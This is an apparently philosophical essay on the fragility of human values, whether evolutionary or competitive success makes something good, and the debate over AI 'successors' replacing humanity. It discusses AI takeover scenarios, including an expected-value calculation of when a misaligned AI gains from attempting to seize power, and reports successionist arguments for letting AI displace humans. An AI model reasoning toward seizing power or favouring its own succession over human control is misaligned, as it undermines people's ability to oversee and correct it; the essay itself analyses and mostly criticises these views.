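The LessWrong Wiki's *Complexity of value* argues from Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest full description, applied here to the goal rather than to the world that results from it. If that description is very long for human values, an AI with a random goal is extremely unlikely to have them. Even if it were only 1,000 bits long, 1,000 coin tosses would have less than a one in 10^300 chance of reproducing it. This is correct, but people who build an AI don't choose its goal at random. They can copy some of the information from human beings, as every child does.

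### The Mickey Mouse machine

Goertzel pressed this point in *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 1* (2012), a debate with Luke Muehlhauser, who was then running the Singularity Institute. They discussed an AI whose goal is to reshape every molecule in the universe into an image of Mickey Mouse. Goertzel thought this goal was stupid and somehow "out of harmony with the Cosmos". Muehlhauser didn't know what that meant. Both men had defined intelligence as skill at achieving goals, and an AI could be extremely skilful at making images of Mickey Mouse, so Muehlhauser saw no reason why it would stop.

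Goertzel thought that a highly intelligent system would be very unlikely to end up with this goal if it interacted freely with the world and could revise its goals in the light of experience. He also doubted that anyone could build a powerful mind driven strictly by explicit goals, because pursuing goals explicitly takes a lot of computation. He thought that real minds do much of what they do without explicit goals, and might drift away from a goal like this. He admitted that he had no rigorous argument, and complained that the Singularity Institute had none either for what he called its "Scary Idea", that an advanced AI built without a strict theory of Friendliness would almost certainly destroy humanity. Muehlhauser agreed that many of his colleagues believed this, and that nobody had published a clear, formal argument for it that satisfied him.

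That was a fair criticism of the institute, but a mind whose goal drifts away from Mickey Mouse might end up with an equally worthless one. One reader suggested that AIs that copy themselves would overtake those that make paperclips, because copies can make more copies, unlike paperclips. Another answered that a paperclip maker could copy itself until it had won and then make the paperclips. Either outcome would be bad for people.

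Goertzel had a better reason for hope, which was that an AI could become acceptable by learning from human beings. He wanted to give it friendly-looking goals and a mind organised roughly like ours, bring it up with care and make it part of society. He and Yudkowsky disagreed sharply about how precise the learning had to be, but by then neither was relying on growth alone to produce good values.

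### Which values would turn up anyway?

In a comment on the 2009 essay, Robin Hanson told Yudkowsky that he had read all the arguments and still disagreed with the conclusion. He asked whether the universe had been terribly lucky to produce human-like values, or whether good values were supposed to become rare only after us. Yudkowsky replied that we judge evolution's path by the values it gave us, so it naturally looks fortunate. This explains why the path looks lucky, but not why a process that once produced values we like could not produce some of them again.

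Yudkowsky came closer to answering that in another comment. He thought an evolved alien species would very probably have something like pleasure and pain, had a moderate chance of wanting steady novelty, and was unlikely to have a sense of humour. For a paperclip maximiser that arose from self-improving software, he rated the chance of pleasure and pain as moderate and the chance of the other two as low. So even he thought evolved aliens might have a good deal in common with us. His argument is more frightening for a single designed mind than for a population of evolving ones.

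Wei Dai went further and sorted human values by the kind of creature likely to have them:

| Creatures likely to have the value | Examples |
|---|---|
| all intelligent beings | power, resources |
| those with roughly human-level brains | boredom, knowledge |
| those that compete under evolution | reproduction, survival, family |
| competitors that can't copy their minds | individual identity, fear of death |
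| competitors that can't stimulate their own pleasure at will | pain, pleasure |
| those that reproduce sexually | beauty, status, sex |
| intelligent ones that reproduce sexually | music, art, literature, humour |
| intelligent ones that can't directly prove what they believe | honesty, reputation, piety |
| those with a particular environment | a taste for salt and sugar |
| those with a particular history | Mozart, devotion to a specific religion |

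Dai thought that only the first row was likely to survive if one AI took over the world suddenly and nobody made a special effort. Many more rows might survive in other futures. But uploads that can copy themselves, adjust their own pleasures, reproduce without sex and show others exactly what they believe would lose the original reasons for five of the ten rows, including nearly everything that Bostrom feared competition would remove.

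Dai later replied to his own comment, saying that he had missed the main point. Keeping many values doesn't help if losing a single critical one makes the future worthless. The table did not show whether we have any such critical values.

Dai's other objection has held up better. He doubted that human values are consistent enough to turn into a machine's utility function. Suppose someone picks A over B, B over C, and C over A. No set of scores can produce those choices, because each option would have to score higher than itself. A programmer who wants scores must overrule at least one of the choices, and Dai saw no principled way to decide which. He asked what could justify giving an AI permanent power over everyone on the basis of such a decision. Even if simple goals are dangerous, people may not know how to write down the complicated ones.

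One reader thought the details of human values were not worth saving. The chess computer Deep Blue judged positions with a formula of 8,000 parts, but engineers who lost the formula could build another if they knew the aim was to win at chess. Our values might likewise be parts of a formula for survival. Another reader replied that a Deep Blue with feelings might love the 8,000 parts for themselves, and wouldn't care that its programmers had only wanted to win. Evolution shaped parental love because it helped genes to spread, but parents do not love their children as a means of spreading genes, and they would not accept a more efficient method as a replacement.

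### Would smarter minds be kinder?

Tim Tyler, commenting on the 2012 dialogue, argued that evolution improves morals along with science and technology, and he therefore expected superintelligences to be "super-moral". He pointed out that people enslave, rob and kill each other less than they used to, and that game theory helps explain why cooperation is beneficial. He thought imagining a random superintelligence was as misleading as predicting what cities look like from the fact that most possible arrangements of bricks are heaps of rubble.

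Carl Shulman agreed that keeping promises, building a reputation and avoiding wasteful fights are useful to agents who have to deal with powerful neighbours. Superintelligences might be better at these things than we are, especially if they can inspect each other's code. But these virtues don't determine what agents do with their slack, the resources they have left over after meeting the demands of competition. Loyalty and cooperation within Genghis Khan's army helped it kill millions of people. He is said to have planned to turn farmland into grassland, until someone persuaded him out of self-interest rather than kindness, by pointing out that living victims could pay tribute.

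Shulman also passed on an argument from Greg Cochran that kindness to the helpless may not last. Being kind to animals may show potential allies that a person can be trusted. Agents that can prove their trustworthiness directly would not need to spend resources on such kindness.

Tyler replied that reputation now leads strangers on different continents to cooperate, and that this more than makes up for what we might lose. He expected some form of large-scale government to decide how fierce competition should be. He also argued that machines sell only if they do useful work, respect their owners and obey the law, and that companies were already building human concerns into products, from car airbags to safety features on blenders. He conceded that a runaway superintelligence was possible and worth worrying about, but thought it unlikely.

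The argument from commerce is reasonable for machines that need customers, but much weaker for machines that own nearly everything. Shulman's distinction also shows how both men could be right about progress, if one compares the future with the past and the other compares it with what was possible. Suppose a society today has 100 units of slack and spends 20 of them on good lives. A later society has 100 million units and spends 0.1 per cent of them, or 100,000, on good lives. It does 5,000 times as much good as today's society, but only 0.1 per cent of the good it could have done.

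### Are other people's values close enough?

In the essay *An even deeper atheism*, Joe Carlsmith thought the best general argument for fragility was a version of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to become less useful once people aim at it. The same things can satisfy two goals in ordinary cases but not in extreme ones. For example, among the foods our ancestors could find, sweeter fruit usually had more energy in it. But a chemist who searches for the sweetest possible substance will find one that is thousands of times sweeter than sugar and has almost no nutritional value. Similarly, an AI with slightly wrong values might reshape the whole universe into something with almost no value by human standards.

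Carlsmith didn't consider this argument airtight, and wanted to know much more about when the two goals diverge. He also cited Katja Grace's observation that Yudkowsky's examples are rather special. Each removes a whole component of human values, such as boredom, while most mistakes may be less drastic. Suppose that the value of a future is the square root of the product of joy and discovery, and that an AI has 100 units to divide between them. An even split is worth 50. If the AI slightly overrates joy and splits the units 60 to 40, the result is worth about 49. If it leaves out discovery, the result is worth nothing. But if value were the sum of joy and discovery, putting all 100 units into joy would lose nothing. So value may be fragile to some mistakes and not others, depending on how its components combine.

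If small differences in values can make a future worthless, the argument applies to differences between people too. Carlsmith has friends who would be happy for the future to consist of one perfect experience repeated forever, or of wonderful lives inside a simulation. Yudkowsky uses both as examples of worthless futures. Carlsmith quoted Scott Alexander's comparison of moral theories to train lines that run together through the middle of a city and end on opposite sides of the map. Under nearly all of these theories, giving to charity is good and stealing from the poor is wrong. Taken to extremes, one would lead to a universe full of rats on heroin, and another to people singing hymns forever inside giant cubes of semiprecious stone.

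Carlsmith described the idea that people would come to agree if they reflected for long enough as a strong and convenient hypothesis that nobody had yet defended properly. Nate Soares, of the institute that Yudkowsky founded, expects the first AIs to be messy collections of parts whose final goals depend on the details of how those parts sort themselves out. Carlsmith pointed out that human minds are like that too. If small differences in values were always fatal, we would have reason to trust only our present selves with the future, since other people's values differ from ours and even reading a book or falling in love might change our own a little.

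Carlsmith did not accept this conclusion. He believed that a great many people with such power would create something far better than paperclips, and he took the absurd result as a reason to question the assumptions behind it, including the assumption that a single agent will push some goal to its limit across the whole universe. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* considers the more hopeful possibility that, in reasonably good conditions, most people with power would come to understand what makes the future good and want to bring it about. If so, even a dictator might have a good chance of creating a mostly great future.

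People whose values never converge can still divide resources. If one person wants a galaxy of bliss and another wants a galaxy of discovery, two galaxies would satisfy both. The same may be true of people and AIs. An AI whose values differ slightly from ours has as much reason to fear our ideal future as we have to fear its ideal future. Suppose it values a world it controls at 100, a world humans control at 1, and a failed attempt to seize power at 0. On average, it gains from attempting to seize power if its chance of success is above 1 per cent. If people can credibly promise it a share of the future that it values at 50, it gains from the attempt only if that chance is above 50 per cent.

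## Does being favoured by evolution make something good?

When Pernar defined good as whatever survives natural selection, and Goertzel looked for principles in harmony with the way the universe develops, both were drawing on an argument much older than AI. In its barest form it has one premise and a conclusion:

1. Evolution favours things that are bigger, more complex or more intelligent.
2. So those things are better, and people should help them along.

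That evolution favours something is a fact about what happens, and it doesn't follow that the thing is good. David Hume complained in the eighteenth century that writers on morals kept moving from "is" to "ought" without explaining how. Adding the premise that whatever evolution favours is good would make the argument valid, but that premise would itself need a defence.

Bostrom used a hypothetical plague to test the premise that being favoured by evolution makes something good. If a new disease killed every mammal on Earth, the germs would have proved fitter than the mammals, but their victory wouldn't be good. He thought few people would defend the premise openly, though deference to the "natural order", or a feeling that might makes right, could remain in "the dark corners of some minds".

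Someone might answer that the plague would be a freak event, and that evolution's long-term direction is upwards, towards minds like ours. This answer keeps the conclusion but changes the premise, so that a thing is good because it is complex or intelligent, whether or not evolution favours it. It also assumes that evolution has a long-term direction, which Darwin's best-known defender denied.

### Huxley's garden and Moore's missing step

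In *Evolution and Ethics* (1893), T. H. Huxley warned an Oxford audience against taking "fittest" to mean "best". What is fittest in nature depends on the conditions. If the northern hemisphere froze again, the fittest plants might be lichens and microscopic algae. If it grew much hotter, the Thames valley might suit only the creatures of a tropical jungle.

Huxley accepted that our moral feelings evolved, but he pointed out that our immoral feelings evolved too, so the thief and the murderer follow nature just as much as the philanthropist. Knowing how both kinds of feeling arose gives us no reason to prefer one to the other. He concluded that a society improves morally by combating the struggle for existence rather than imitating it, and that it should try to make as many people as possible fit to survive. Andrew Seth, in *Man's Place in the Cosmos* (1893), remarked that this seemed like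 a retraction, coming from such a champion of evolution.

In an introduction he added in 1894, Huxley compared civilisation to a walled garden. The gardener keeps out the weeds and grows plants that could not compete with them outside. If the gardener leaves, the weeds take over again, because they were always fitter for that soil. Huxley also insisted that a theory of evolution has to allow for standing still and going backwards as well as progress.

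G. E. Moore made the logical point more exactly in *Principia Ethica* (1903), with Herbert Spencer as his example. Spencer had argued in *The Data of Ethics* (1879) that the most evolved conduct is peaceful and cooperative, and that conduct gains "ethical sanction" as it comes closer to this. Moore replied, in the chapter *Naturalistic Ethics*, that Spencer had shown only which conduct is more evolved and had "omitted the most essential step" of showing that more evolved conduct is better.

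Moore thought that no definition could justify the step from "more evolved" to "better". If "better" meant "more evolved", asking whether more evolved conduct is better would be like asking whether bachelors are unmarried. But people can seriously ask whether more evolved conduct is better, and disagree about the answer. Philosophers call this the open-question argument.

Moore described three claims linking evolution to ethics that involve no fallacy. First, evolution may in fact have been progress, but people would have to judge its results one by one, since human beings could be better than their ancestors overall and still have worse backs. Second, being more evolved may go along with being better. To find that out, we would first have to work out what is good, and then we would hardly need evolution as a guide. Third, studying evolution may show what people can achieve and how. For example,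 someone who wants a more cooperative society will do better if they know how easily cheats can spread in one. Moore called this last role humble and observed that writers on evolution and ethics rarely limited themselves to it.

Moore also thought these writers were confusing a law with an event. Natural selection is a law, since the same conditions always lead to the same results. The rise from simple creatures to human beings is an event that happened because conditions on Earth were suitable for a time, and under other conditions the same law would produce decline or extinction. An outcome isn't good just because a law of nature produced it. Moore suggested that people respect the rise because they mistake it for a law of nature, and respect laws of nature because they think the rise is one.

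### What a naturalist could answer

Moore's argument about definitions proves less than he thought. People could once seriously ask whether water is H₂O, because the two terms differ in meaning, but water is H₂O all the same. Goodness might likewise turn out to be some natural property, even if the word "good" doesn't mean that property. But chemists accepted the formula for water because it explained what they observed, such as the amounts of hydrogen and oxygen they got by splitting it. A naturalist who says that goodness is evolutionary success would have to explain our firmest judgements about good and bad, or show why so many of them are mistaken. Bostrom's plague is a serious problem for this theory because it conflicts with one of those judgements.

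The philosopher John Dewey gave a better version in an 1898 essay that shares Huxley's title, *Evolution and Ethics*. He argued that the human environment includes laws, customs and other people's expectations, so people have to be fit for these too. A bully who would have done well in a forest may end up in prison. On this view, the gardener is one part of nature controlling another, rather than someone fighting nature. Dewey noticed that Huxley had not meant the opposition between nature and morality to be absolute. The Spectator's *Professor Huxley on Ethics and Cosmic Forces* had made a related point the week after the lecture, arguing that evolution produced both competition and the moral laws that restrain it.

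Both replies are right about nature, and Huxley's picture of a war between morality and the cosmos is overdrawn. But if competition and the restraint of competition both evolved, we can't decide which to prefer by asking which evolved. Dewey would also have to show that the society people adapt to is a good one. On a slave plantation, the man best suited to his social surroundings might be a brutal overseer. Dewey could answer that plantations did not last, and that fitness includes fitness for future conditions. But some cruel societies lasted for centuries, and we can judge that they were cruel without knowing when they collapsed.

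Modern evolutionary theorists may be able to avoid the fallacy. Susana Nuccetelli observes in *Moral Knowledge* that they can now claim to rely neither on a definition of a moral term nor on an inference from facts to what people ought to do. One such argument is that if we have our moral beliefs only because they helped our ancestors breed, we have less reason to trust them. That may be a good reason for modesty, but it doesn't support growth as a goal. A wish to expand is at least as likely as kindness to have helped our ancestors breed, so it deserves at least as much suspicion.

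### The will of the universe

Effective accelerationism, a movement that began online in 2022 and wants technology to advance as fast as possible, bases its argument on physics instead of biology. The physicist Guillaume Verdon, writing as Beff Jezos, set out its reasoning in *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* (2022). He started from Jeremy England's work on "dissipative adaptation", which concerns how matter with an outside source of energy, such as sunlight, can settle into arrangements that are good at absorbing that energy and releasing it as heat. Verdon concluded that the universe favours matter that captures more free energy (energy that can do work) and turns it into entropy, or roughly disorder. He described evolution, intelligence and capitalism as forms of this process, and wrote that the movement aims to follow the "will of the universe".

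A reader replied beneath the essay with a story about a doctor who could treat your mother's cancer but refuses, saying it is the will of the universe that the nitrogen and carbon in her body should feed younger living things. He then spends the rest of the visit explaining soil chemistry. His explanation may be accurate, but it is no reason to let her die.

The physics is also weaker than the slogan. *The predictive power of dissipative adaptation* describes the movement's central idea as a simple and powerful principle that favours ever more complex, intelligent and productive life over the alternatives. The theorem that Verdon relied on compares a process only with its own reverse. In a simple form:

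*P*(forward) / *P*(reverse) = *e*^(Δ*S*/*k*)

Here Δ*S* is the entropy the process produces and *k* is a constant of nature. A process that produces more entropy is therefore harder to undo, but it isn't always more likely to happen. Suppose process A produces 10*k* of entropy and happens once in 10,000 attempts, while process B produces 5*k* and happens once in 100. Both are consistent with the theorem if A runs backwards about once in 220 million attempts and B about once in 15,000. B still happens 100 times as often as A, although it produces half as much entropy.

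Turning free energy into entropy is also a strange standard of value. By that standard, a forest fire is better than the forest, because it can release in an afternoon the energy that trees took a century to store. Verdon seems to have wanted something else, because in the sentence about the will of the universe he wrote of converting free energy into "utility", not entropy. But physics doesn't define utility, so deciding what counts as utility requires asking what is good, which is the step that Moore accused Spencer of leaving out.

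Verdon told his readers not to worry about "zombie" forms of intelligence, which would presumably feel nothing, because conscious minds would outcompete them. He supposed that consciousness arises naturally in any mind that is large and complicated enough. Bostrom's story of mental modules that gradually replace conscious workers shows how Verdon's forecast could go wrong. Verdon would not have needed to reassure readers that the winners would be conscious if winning were all that mattered.

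### Intelligence for its own sake

Verdon credited the English philosopher Nick Land with emphasising that capitalism is a form of intelligence. Land also made a more radical argument, which the blogger Malcolm Pollack quotes in *Of Machines and Monkeys* (2017). Land rejected the orthogonality thesis, the claim that a highly intelligent mind could pursue almost any goal, which Yudkowsky had come to believe. He started from the AI researcher Steve Omohundro's point, which both sides accept, that almost any goal gives a mind reasons to preserve itself, use its resources efficiently, acquire more of them and be creative. Land claimed that these drives "exhaust the domain of real purposes", because ultimate goals have only ever arisen in nature from means that outgrew their original use.

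People probably came to enjoy company because it helped to keep their ancestors alive, but this history doesn't support Land's conclusion. If means can grow into ends, then friendship is now an end for people who love their friends, and Omohundro's list leaves out some real purposes.

Pollack granted that Land might be right about the history, but objected that Land could not know there is no purpose beyond nature. If there is none, Pollack added, people are free to choose their own goals, and his might be to make human societies happier or simply to love his neighbour. Land called such human concerns "monkey business", and Pollack replied that he was "with the monkeys".

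In another essay, "Will-to-Think", Land imagined someone offering Gandhi a pill that would make him far more intelligent but might change his values in ways he could not foresee. Land argued that anyone who refuses the pill trusts something more than intelligence as a guide to doing right, and that any reasoned defence of the refusal relies on the intelligence they claim not to trust. He expected minds that put thinking first to win against those that hold something back.

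Land was right that people who never examine their values can't find out that they are wrong. But someone can trust thinking and still be wary of a particular pill. A person's values can change in ways they could not foresee without their having learned anything, as may happen after a brain injury. To tell whether the pill had improved Gandhi's judgement or merely replaced it, people would have to examine his reasons for changing his mind. Gandhi could also ask for a quarter of the dose, or for a version that wears off.

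It isn't clear that the most intelligent minds would win, either. A human brain is about 2 per cent of the body's weight but uses about 20 per cent of its energy, and most living things, including Huxley's lichens, survive with no brain at all. A mind that puts all its resources into becoming more intelligent has none left to defend itself. Selection therefore favours enough intelligence for the circumstances, not as much as possible.

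According to one of Pollack's readers, Land later argued that intelligence survives, so even people who don't value it for its own sake would do well to favour it. This argument treats intelligence as a means to survival, as Moravec treated growth. In Triple Ampersand's *Rational Inhumanism Vs Landian Anti-Philosophy* (2025), the philosopher Reza Negarestani was deliberately impolite in responding to Land, on the grounds that a position can make itself immune to reasons. A forecast of victory can work this way, since repeating that the winners will win doesn't answer the objection that they might be dreadful.

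### Growth with everything else held fixed

Growth may still be good without evolution's support, just as happiness is. Sandberg, for example, valued complexity without that support. Moore proposed testing whether something is good in itself by imagining that it exists entirely alone and asking whether its existence would be good. He imagined two worlds that nobody could ever see, one as beautiful as possible and the other a heap of filth. He thought it better for the beautiful one to exist, although later in the book he treated the value of unseen beauty as negligible.

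The same test can be applied to growth instead of beauty, using two planets that no conscious being will ever visit. On one, machines that feel nothing build increasingly intricate towers, while on the other, similar machines keep rebuilding the same tower. Some people, like I. J. Good, will give both planets a value of zero. Others will slightly prefer the planet with the growing towers, but they should check that they aren't just enjoying the thought of watching them, since the example allows no observers. They could also ask whether they would let a child have toothache for an hour to bring the growing towers into existence. If they wouldn't, they don't value unseen growth very much.

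Now suppose each planet has the same number of people, all in the same constant pain. On one planet they make new discoveries every year, and on the other their science never advances. The discoveries never relieve the pain, so the planets differ only in their scientific progress. Many of us would still feel that something worthwhile was happening on the first planet, though not enough to make us glad that its people existed.

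If the population grows instead of the science, even this small attraction disappears, because more people are in pain. Desmond (2023) makes a similar point in *Future Human Success* about numbers and ecological dominance, which biologists use to measure the success of other species, such as ants, which they call one of evolution's great success stories. But a human population could grow explosively while its members became more miserable, and Desmond thinks such growth brings to mind parasites and cancers. He adds that it can defeat itself, since a population that uses up its surroundings will later shrink.

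Moore had already made a similar argument against Spencer, who seemed to hold that more life is better as long as life is pleasant on the whole. Suppose ten people in one world enjoy 100 units of pleasure each, and 1,000 people in another enjoy one unit each. Both worlds contain 1,000 units, so they are equally good if pleasure is all that matters. The second world is better under Spencer's rule because it contains more life. According to *Naturalistic Ethics*, Spencer must therefore have valued the quantity of life for its own sake, even though he also wrote that pleasure was the ultimate aim.

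The opposite test is to take away growth and leave everything else, as in a town with good music, close friendships and work that people enjoy. The songs and the seasons vary, but nothing in the town will ever become larger, cleverer or more complex. If growth is the only final value, a thousand years of life there are worth nothing, which is very hard to believe. The static society that Bostrom thought undesirable had also banned experiments, so its members had lost their freedom as well, whereas the people in this town have lost only growth.

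Arithmetic makes further trouble for anyone who values nothing but growth. Let *K* be the amount of whatever should grow, such as knowledge. The sum of all its rises and falls over any period is:

total growth = *K*(end) − *K*(start)

If growth is measured as the net change from start to end, a civilisation that flourishes for a million years and then falls back to where it began scores zero. If only increases count, a town that burned and replaced its library of 100,000 books every century would add a million books in a thousand years, while a town that looked after its library would add none. To avoid both results, people who favour growth have to value knowledge or complexity while it lasts, as well as its increase.

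A more modest view survives all these tests. Discovery and development may be some goods among others, and may matter most in lives that are already worth living. A woman who keeps learning until she is eighty seems to have a better life than an equally happy woman who stopped at twenty. Moore held that the value of a whole need not equal the sum of the values of its parts, which would explain why learning can add a lot to her life when growth adds so little to the planet of machines. Someone who holds this view has reason to want growth, but not to let it destroy the other things that make it worth having.

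Some environmental philosophers go further and value the process itself. They think nature as a whole is valuable for its own sake because it has produced so many valuable things. Elliot (2005), in *Instrumental Value in Nature as a Basis for the Intrinsic Value*, reports the objection that this seems bizarre, because a thing's usefulness is not normally a reason to value it for its own sake. The view may not be so bizarre, since a family might treasure a grandfather's worn-out tools because of the houses he built with them. But they would have to value the houses first, and they would be unlikely to use the tools to knock the houses down. Similarly, valuing evolution for what it has produced is a poor reason to let it destroy those things.

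### If we might be wrong about value

The best argument for competition may not depend on growth being good. People have been badly wrong about values before, and we are probably wrong about something now, so it would be reckless to lock the future into today's opinions and safer to have many ways of life going on at once. John Stuart Mill called these "experiments of living".

Verdon made a case of this kind too. He argued that people who try to steer a society from the top have crude models and poor information, and that corruption at the top can spoil the whole system. He therefore wanted to preserve variety and the freedom to experiment. He cited a theorem of the biologist R. A. Fisher, on which the average fitness of a population rises in proportion to the variance in fitness among its members. For two types with shares *p* and 1 − *p*, whose growth rates differ by *d*, the variance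 is:

*p*(1 − *p*)*d*²

This variance is largest when both types are equally common, because *p*(1 − *p*) is then 0.25. Once the fitter type makes up 99 per cent of the population, it is 0.0099, so about 96 per cent of the variance is gone. Competition uses up the variety that Verdon wanted to protect, unless new types keep appearing or somebody shelters the old ones. In farming, for example, many of the Irish poor in the 1840s depended on a single high-yielding potato, the Lumper, and blight destroyed it. Gene banks now keep old crop strains that hardly any farmer would choose to plant, and the people who run them don't need to know which strain will matter.

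An experiment is also of little use unless somebody learns from it. Suppose there are two ways of life and each is equally likely to be the better one. A future based on the better one is worth 100, and a future based on the other is worth nothing. There are several ways to choose between them:

- If people commit to one now, the future is worth 50 on average.
- If they try both for a while, and can then identify the better one four times out of five, it is worth 80, less the cost of the trial.
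- If the two ways of life compete until only one is left, and winning has nothing to do with being better, it is worth 50.
- If they compete and the better one wins six times out of ten, it is worth 60.

The numbers are invented, but they show that someone who prefers unrestrained competition has to believe winning is a more reliable sign of value than people's considered judgement. Hanson tries to show something like this by appealing to competition's long record. Uncertainty about values doesn't show it, because even if nobody could ever tell which way of life was better, people could give half the world to each and be sure of 50 instead of gambling on 100 or nothing.

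Leaving everyone alone may not produce much variety either. Desmond argues that when individuals pursue their own well-being however they like, they compete for a few scarce things that bring status, such as nice houses, good education, well-paid jobs and attractive partners. Families who are free to live in many different ways may all bid for houses near the same school. Desmond is arguing against the hope that people will use technology to enhance themselves in many different ways. Parents who would have been happy with a dreamy child might choose enhancements that help with exams because other parents have done so.

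People who might be wrong should also be careful about doing anything they can't undo. A community that gives up music can take it up again, as long as it keeps some instruments and somebody remembers how to play. If its members remove their own capacity to enjoy music, they may never find out what they have lost, and if they also outbreed everyone else, nobody who can still enjoy it will be left to tell them.

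The eugenicists were confident and did things that nobody could undo. According to Desmond, they feared that better food and medicine had disrupted natural selection and were letting the wrong people have the most children. Their remedies included forced sterilisation and laws against mixed marriages. They considered themselves progressive, and they were mistaken about both heredity and ethics. Their history is a warning against letting a few people decide who should flourish, and equally against using evolutionary fitness to decide.

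Uncertainty doesn't justify every experiment. We can be more confident that torture is bad than that any theory about the distant future is true, so we don't need to cause suffering across a whole planet to find out what would result.

Verdon suggested a milder contest in which an archipelago of self-governing communities compete for members and capital until several workable models emerge. A community can fail because its members leave, and they can take what they have learned with them, whereas failure in natural selection means death or having no descendants. But people can leave only if somebody protects their freedom to do so and stops large communities from absorbing small ones, so even this contest needs rules. Those rules can be much simpler than a plan for how everyone should live, which answers part of Verdon's complaint about top-down control.

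Bostrom thought that even a single world authority would not have to forbid novelty, because it could step in later if an experiment turned out to be dangerous. But people who doubt their own values also have reason to limit the power of an authority whose mistakes could be permanent.

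## Should humans welcome successors that outcompete them?

Some people would welcome one change that nobody could undo. They favour succession, the replacement of humanity by AI as the main bearer of civilisation, and their critics call them successionists. They give at least three different reasons:

- Welfare: the machines would be conscious and have lives worth living, perhaps better ones than ours.
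- Kinship: the machines would be our descendants, because we made and taught them, so humanity would continue through them.
- Victory: the machines would have outcompeted us, and winning shows that they deserve our place.

The appeal to victory is a competitive-growth view, but the appeals to welfare and kinship are not. If machines that feel nothing came from another planet and conquered the Earth, only someone who thinks that winning shows worth would have a reason to be pleased. If the conquerors were blissfully happy, someone who cares only about welfare might be pleased too. An unconscious machine that had read every human book and carried on our projects would be kin to us of a sort, but it would have no welfare.

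### The advocates and their reasons

The title of Hans Moravec's *Mind Children* presents intelligent machines as our offspring. He expected them to take over human culture and carry it on without our bodies, and he thought living people might join them as uploads. The AI safety researcher Jan Kulveit, in *The Memetics of AI Successionism* (2025), quotes Moravec as saying he is less alarmed than many people by such machines because he considers them "our progeny" and "ourselves in more potent form". But when Moravec told Mark Dery that what matters is what's left over, he didn't mention whose children the survivors would be, though most parents would object if a stranger's children drove out their own.

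The AI researcher Hugo de Garis named the two sides of the dispute in *The Artilect War* (2005). His Cosmists want to build "artilects", machines of godlike intelligence, even though these might exterminate humanity. His Terrans would go to war to stop the Cosmists, and de Garis expected billions of people to die. Cosmists value artilects mainly because they would be far more intelligent than humans, which makes this close to a growth view. But because Cosmists want to build artilects, they must consider them valuable before they have outcompeted anyone.

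Google co-founder Larry Page called Elon Musk a "specieist" at Musk's birthday party in 2015 for preferring humans to future digital life forms, according to a press account that Scott Alexander quotes in *Should The Future Be Human?* (2024). Musk replied that he was indeed pro-human. The charge makes most sense as an appeal to welfare. Page seems to have thought that Musk was counting a mind's species against it, as a racist counts a person's race against them. The second-hand remark doesn't show whether Page would also have welcomed machines that felt nothing.

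Musk may have moved towards Page's view since then. *Would the Singularity Foment War?* (Torres, 2026) quotes an October 2026 post in which Musk called spreading superintelligence to the stars "a great success condition for a biological bootloader". A bootloader is a small program that starts a computer and then hands over to the main system. Many readers took Musk to mean that machines should replace us, though Musk didn't say in the post what should happen to people afterwards.

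Matthew Barnett made the case against species preference more fully in *A reflection on the posts I have written*. He thinks future AIs are quite likely to be moral patients, beings whose welfare matters for their own sake. He argues that nobody should discriminate against them for being made of silicon instead of carbon, or for having come from deep learning instead of natural selection. In his view, anyone who wants to treat them as property should give an ethical reason beyond their not being human. But this is an argument for equal treatment, and people can treat AIs as equals without letting AIs displace them.

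Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning (training an AI through rewards), bases his case for welcoming successors mostly on kinship. He told a reporter for Jacobin's *Can Humanity Survive AI?* (2024) that biological extinction was not the point, because the light of humanity (our understanding, our intelligence and perhaps our consciousness) "can go on without meat humans". Kulveit also quotes him comparing AIs to children, whom we guide but don't control like machines.

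Sutton also says that succession is coming anyway. In the abstract of a February 2026 talk, *The future of AI*, he described AI as the inevitable next big step in the development of the universe, which people should embrace with "courage, pride, and a sense of adventure". NUS News, in *Experience beats knowledge*, reports him calling the creation of superintelligent agents an "unalloyed good". Like the effective accelerationists who want to follow the will of the universe, he moves quickly from what will happen to how we should feel about it. Pride would be more fitting if the machines were like our children, so his case for it depends on that comparison.

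Daniel Faggella, an AI market researcher, has done the most to organise people around the idea. He uses the phrase "worthy successor" for an AI so far beyond us that we would want it to replace humanity. According to Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026), he told an audience in New York that consciousness may be the rarest and most precious thing in the universe. He compared it to a flame and humanity to the torch that carries it, and asked whether we should let AI take over if it could carry the flame much further. Faggella evidently wants growth, but in something he already considers valuable. The word "worthy" also implies that a successor could outcompete us without being worthy.

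### What if the successors feel nothing?

Alexander's answer depended on what the successors were like. In his optimistic story, AIs resemble cleverer humans. They live peacefully alongside humans for a while, then settle the galaxy while most humans stay on Earth. Humans can't understand the AIs' art, just as a caveman couldn't understand James Joyce's *Ulysses*, but it is still art. In his pessimistic story, a machine whose only goal is to make paperclips kills everyone and turns the galaxy into paperclips without feeling anything. He expected the default outcome to fall somewhere in between.

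If consciousness comes with all information processing, anything clever enough to outcompete us will probably be at least as conscious as we are. But consciousness may depend on a few special kinds of processing. Alexander pointed out that human consciousness seems closely linked to brain waves, and that current AIs have nothing like them.

Some philosophers reply that the universe has probably produced many sophisticated minds, made of many different materials, and that it would be a remarkable coincidence if only those built like ours were conscious. This is a good reason to doubt that consciousness requires flesh, but a much weaker reason to think that a particular AI is conscious, because there could be many ways to produce clever behaviour and only some of them might involve feeling.

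Someone who cares only about welfare therefore has reason to wait. Suppose a future led by humans is worth 100, one led by conscious AIs is worth 120, and one led by unconscious AIs is worth nothing. If there is a 70 per cent chance that the AIs would be conscious, handing over now is worth 84 on average, less than the 100 from keeping humans in charge. If people could first find out whether the AIs were conscious, and hand over only if they were, the average would be 114. The research would be worth doing unless it reduced the value of the future by more than 14.

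Knowing for certain which AIs are conscious would not settle how to weigh their interests against ours. Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong (2025), in *Sacrificing Humans for Insects and AI*, consider the possibility that AI systems will soon be sentient, and that their interests might then outweigh ours. Even if each AI mattered only a hundredth as much as a person, ten trillion of them would together matter about twelve times as much as eight billion people. Dan Hendrycks (2026), in *Suicidal Compassion*, warns that some utilitarians at AI companies, who judge outcomes by total well-being, imagine a universe full of blissful AIs and might risk human extinction to bring it about.

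Alexander wanted more than bliss from AI successors. He would accept them more readily if they were distinct individuals who cared about art, science and philosophy. He thought a machine with almost any goal would study physics, because physics is useful, but that music might be an accident of how human brains work and could easily disappear. One of his readers answered that the source of joy shouldn't matter, just as we shouldn't think less of someone who enjoys genre novels instead of great literature. Another thought joy was only a measure of what is good. On that view, pleasure is a natural signal that learning, play and friendship are good, and people who filled the universe with pure pleasure would be producing the signal without the things it indicates.

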